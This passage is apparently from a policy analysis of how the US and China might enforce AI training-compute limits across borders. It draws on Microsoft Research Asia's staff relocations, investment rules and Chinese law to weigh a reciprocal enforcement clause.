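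The Biden administration privately asked Microsoft about the laboratory while drafting the restrictions on American investment in China that took effect in January 2025. These bar American companies from investing in Chinese businesses that develop an AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would probably also stop an American company from expanding its own Chinese subsidiary into such work. China's Order 837 on overseas investment has no comparable threshold. The American rule is a partial example of a government limiting training abroad through the parent company, but it is meant to keep technology from China and would not apply to the same training run in Vancouver.

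Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided to move some of its best people instead, according to two of Reuters' sources. In January 2024 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had said there had been "no discussion or advocacy to close" it. Four people told the New York Times at the time that closing or moving it had come up, although Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep it. Lee's denial was probably too broad, since two news organizations heard similar accounts more than two years apart.

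The laboratory has since spread to other countries. In June 2023 TechNode, citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft was applying for visas to move leading researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. Sites in Tokyo and Singapore followed. Microsoft Research Asia now lists staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. According to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026), the Singapore site works with local government, universities and industry.

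The US government did not need China's help for any of this, because it controlled access to the chips and could put pressure on the lab's parent company, Microsoft, which took the remaining steps itself.

### Who accepted a move

In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. About a third accepted, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Many senior engineers left instead for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families.

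This is the best available evidence of what might happen if a government forced an overseas team to close, but it is not very precise. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered transfers but declined to give details. Smith testified to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2024 that the company had made 700 or 800 offers.

The offer also extended well beyond the laboratory, whose 200 people could have made up at most a fifth of the 1,000 recipients. It covered engineers in cloud computing and machine learning, most of them Chinese nationals, and the other destinations included Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amid US-China Tensions... MS Proposes Overseas Relocation to Hundreds of AI Employees*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft had about 7,000 engineers in its Asia-Pacific research and development group.

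It is also unclear whether people who refused to move kept their jobs. Smith testified that they would "need to move out of China in order to keep the job they have". But Microsoft told China Daily that employees who stayed could "continue in their current positions", as the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. If Smith was right, about two thirds of the engineers gave up their jobs rather than move. That share is weaker evidence of how strongly they wanted to stay if the statement to China Daily was right, because they had much less to lose by refusing.

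Some engineers would have left even without an offer. Reuters reports that about 17 per cent of Microsoft's staff in China left each year in the mid-2010s, and that the company later reduced the rate to below 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, about 100 of the 1,000 would have left within a year.

The known departures from the laboratory itself mostly fit Reuters' account. Cao Ting, a research manager, joined Tsinghua University in July 2025, according to MGR Online's *โบยบินจากอเมริกาอีกหนึ่งคน มหาวิทยาลัยชิงหวาต้อนรับ“เฉา ถิง” นักวิจัยAI ของไมโครซอฟต์*, a Thai article based on a South China Morning Post report. The head of her new institute used to run Microsoft's laboratory. Liu Tie-Yan, a former vice-president of the laboratory, became the founding head of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. In June 2025, Microsoft laid off the whole AI for Science team, which he had once led. One exception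 is Liu Jing, a senior researcher who will join the University of Utah in January 2027, according to 张 (2026), *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA*.

Other American companies have closed research sites in China outright. IBM shut its main research and development operation there in August 2024, affecting more than 1,000 employees. Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025, and one of its scientists blamed tensions between the United States and China. Neither company appears to have published what happened to the staff. Earlier in 2025, Microsoft had closed a separate Shanghai laboratory for AI and connected devices, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*.

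### The same rate in California

Suppose Beijing orders a Chinese company to close a 100-person research team in California, and the company offers everyone a job in China. If a third accept, as happened at Microsoft, about 33 people move to China and come under the Chinese limit on AI. The other 67 or so stay in the United States or go elsewhere.

The real rate could be higher, mainly because of visas. The Chinese engineers who turned Microsoft down could stay in China indefinitely, whereas a Chinese researcher on an American work visa would usually have only 60 days after the job ended to find a way to stay. Family ties might also raise the rate, since Microsoft was asking people to move away from their relatives and the Chinese company would be asking some of its staff to return to theirs.

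Pay and exit bans could lower the rate. American companies can offer very high salaries to people who have trained large models. A researcher offered a job in Beijing would also have to consider whether China would let them leave again. Someone with an American spouse and children at school in San Jose might refuse for that reason alone.

Acceptance rates could also differ widely within the team without changing the overall rate much. If 60 of the 100 researchers are Chinese citizens, and half of them accept along with a tenth of the other 40, 34 people move. That is almost the same total as before, but 30 Chinese citizens remain abroad. The citizenship version of the promise would still cover those 30, while the control version would stop covering them once they left the company.

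### How the two directions differ

Exchanging home and host does not produce an exact mirror image.

| | Chinese-owned team in California | American-owned laboratory in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Control of advanced chips | The United States, as host | The United States, as home state |
| Power to hold researchers | China, if its citizens visit | China, over citizens who already live there |
| Changing employer | Very few restrictions, but visas may set a deadline | Employers may pay staff not to join a competitor for up to two years |
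| Host's power over the laboratory | Subpoenas, sanctions and export rules, which a company can challenge in court | Broad security laws, with less chance of a successful challenge |
| Frontier work | ByteDance recruits for pretraining | Research on large models, but no known frontier training run |

The United States controls the best chips and China has more power over the people, and these are the two most useful powers over both Chinese companies' laboratories in the United States and American companies' laboratories in China. Washington could cut off computing power to a laboratory in San Jose or Beijing. It could also forbid American citizens in Beijing to help with certain work, but it has no general power to call them home, and most of the engineers Microsoft tried to move were not American. China can stop its own citizens from leaving Beijing, so it could prevent Microsoft from moving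 them to Vancouver.

China's restrictions on changing employers are less of an obstacle in practice than they appear in law. Companies may use them only for certain staff, such as senior managers and people who know trade secrets, and must pay compensation while the restriction lasts. Many Microsoft researchers joined Chinese companies despite the restrictions.

American politicians worry more about whether China could force the laboratory to cooperate. At the 2024 hearing, Representative Carlos Gimenez asked Smith about a Chinese law that requires organizations to help the country's intelligence agencies. Smith replied that Microsoft did not comply with it, and that China does not always apply the laws it enacts. Gimenez said he did not trust that answer, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024).

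Microsoft rejected all 25 legal requests for customer data that it received from Chinese police in 2021 and 2022, according to Smith's written answers. This is some evidence that the company can refuse Chinese officials, but the requests did not concern the laboratory's research. If relations got worse, China could also start enforcing laws that it has not yet enforced against Microsoft. China accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, so threatening the company's sales would probably be less effective than pressuring its Chinese staff.

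The laboratory works on large models. In December 2025, Microsoft Research advertised for a senior researcher there with experience of language models and the systems used to train them. Other vacancies for work on foundation models, which can be the basis for many applications, were in Singapore and Hong Kong. An internship in Beijing was on making language models follow human values, so closing the laboratory could also stop safety research, as in San Jose.

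Microsoft seems to build its largest models outside the Beijing laboratory, which belongs to Microsoft Research. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* reports that in 2026 the company's AI Frontiers research group moved from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, a separate division that plans a laboratory for superintelligence. Microsoft's restrictions make it unlikely that a researcher in Beijing could start a large training run on chips in the United States, though it is possible in principle.

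### Would China enforce an American promise?

Suppose the United States promised that no American company would train a model above 10^26 FLOP anywhere, and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory prepared to train one. The US government could order Microsoft to stop the project. Microsoft could then close the laboratory's accounts and end its access to American data centres, probably without needing help from Chinese officials.

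If the researchers resigned together and continued the work at a new Chinese company, Washington would need China's help to stop them. With Chinese money and chips, they would fall outside the version of the American promise based on control. Unless China had also accepted a limit, it would have little reason to stop them, and it might want the new company to succeed. Judging by the relocation figures, many of the researchers would probably prefer this to leaving China.

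China might also obstruct an American investigation. Under Decree 835 it could forbid the laboratory to hand over records held in Beijing, as it did when EU investigators asked for Nuctech's records. Microsoft might have copies in the United States, but it would not have records of work its former staff had done for the new company. There appears to be no public case of China closing an American laboratory at Washington's request, so there is no precedent for judging whether it would.

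If China had accepted the same limit for all developers on its territory, Chinese inspectors would treat Microsoft's laboratory like any other in Beijing. They would be enforcing China's promise, whether or not the United States had made one.

### A reciprocal clause

The two governments could therefore agree to enforce the limit for each other. A reciprocal clause might require each country to:

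- apply the limit to every developer on its territory, whoever owns the company
- order its own companies to keep their laboratories in the other country within the limit.

Neither government appears to have proposed this. The first duty resembles Article IV of the MIRI draft. The second would also give the home state a role, so if Microsoft's laboratory exceeded the limit, China could stop the work in Beijing and the United States could give orders to the parent company.

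The best reason for the clause is that most researchers seem likely to stay where they are. In the California example, 67 of 100 people remained outside China after their team closed. Under the reciprocal clause, those who joined an American competitor would face the same limit there. The clause would also remove much of the incentive to close a competitor's laboratory to hire its staff.

The strongest argument against the clause is that it has this advantage only if the United States limits its own companies, including those already training larger models than their Chinese competitors. Trump's remarks on regulation make that look unlikely, and a government that objected to a general limit would object for the same reason to a clause that created one.

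A narrower clause, in which each government promised to act only against laboratories that belonged to the other country's companies, might be easier to sign, but it would mostly change who employed the researchers. The United States would have to stop a ByteDance team in San Jose while Google continued similar work nearby, and the ByteDance researchers could apply to Google. In Beijing, Microsoft's staff could go to DeepSeek.

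It would also be a bad deal for China. Its companies could lose teams that recruit for frontier work in California, while the United States would give up little beyond what Microsoft had already restricted in Beijing. If the United States later ignored a Chinese-owned team that broke the limit, China could threaten to ignore a similar breach by Microsoft's laboratory, but the threat would be weak while the United States controlled the laboratory's chips and parent company.

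Inspections would be another difficulty, since Chinese officials would have a treaty right to examine Microsoft's laboratory and American officials would have the same right at ByteDance's. To protect commercial secrets, inspectors could begin with chip counts and electricity use, and ask for code only if they found signs of a breach in those records.

A clause between China and the United States would also leave out Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and the European cities where the two countries' companies now do research. If it became harder to train a large model in Beijing and San Jose, the companies could do more of their work in those other cities.
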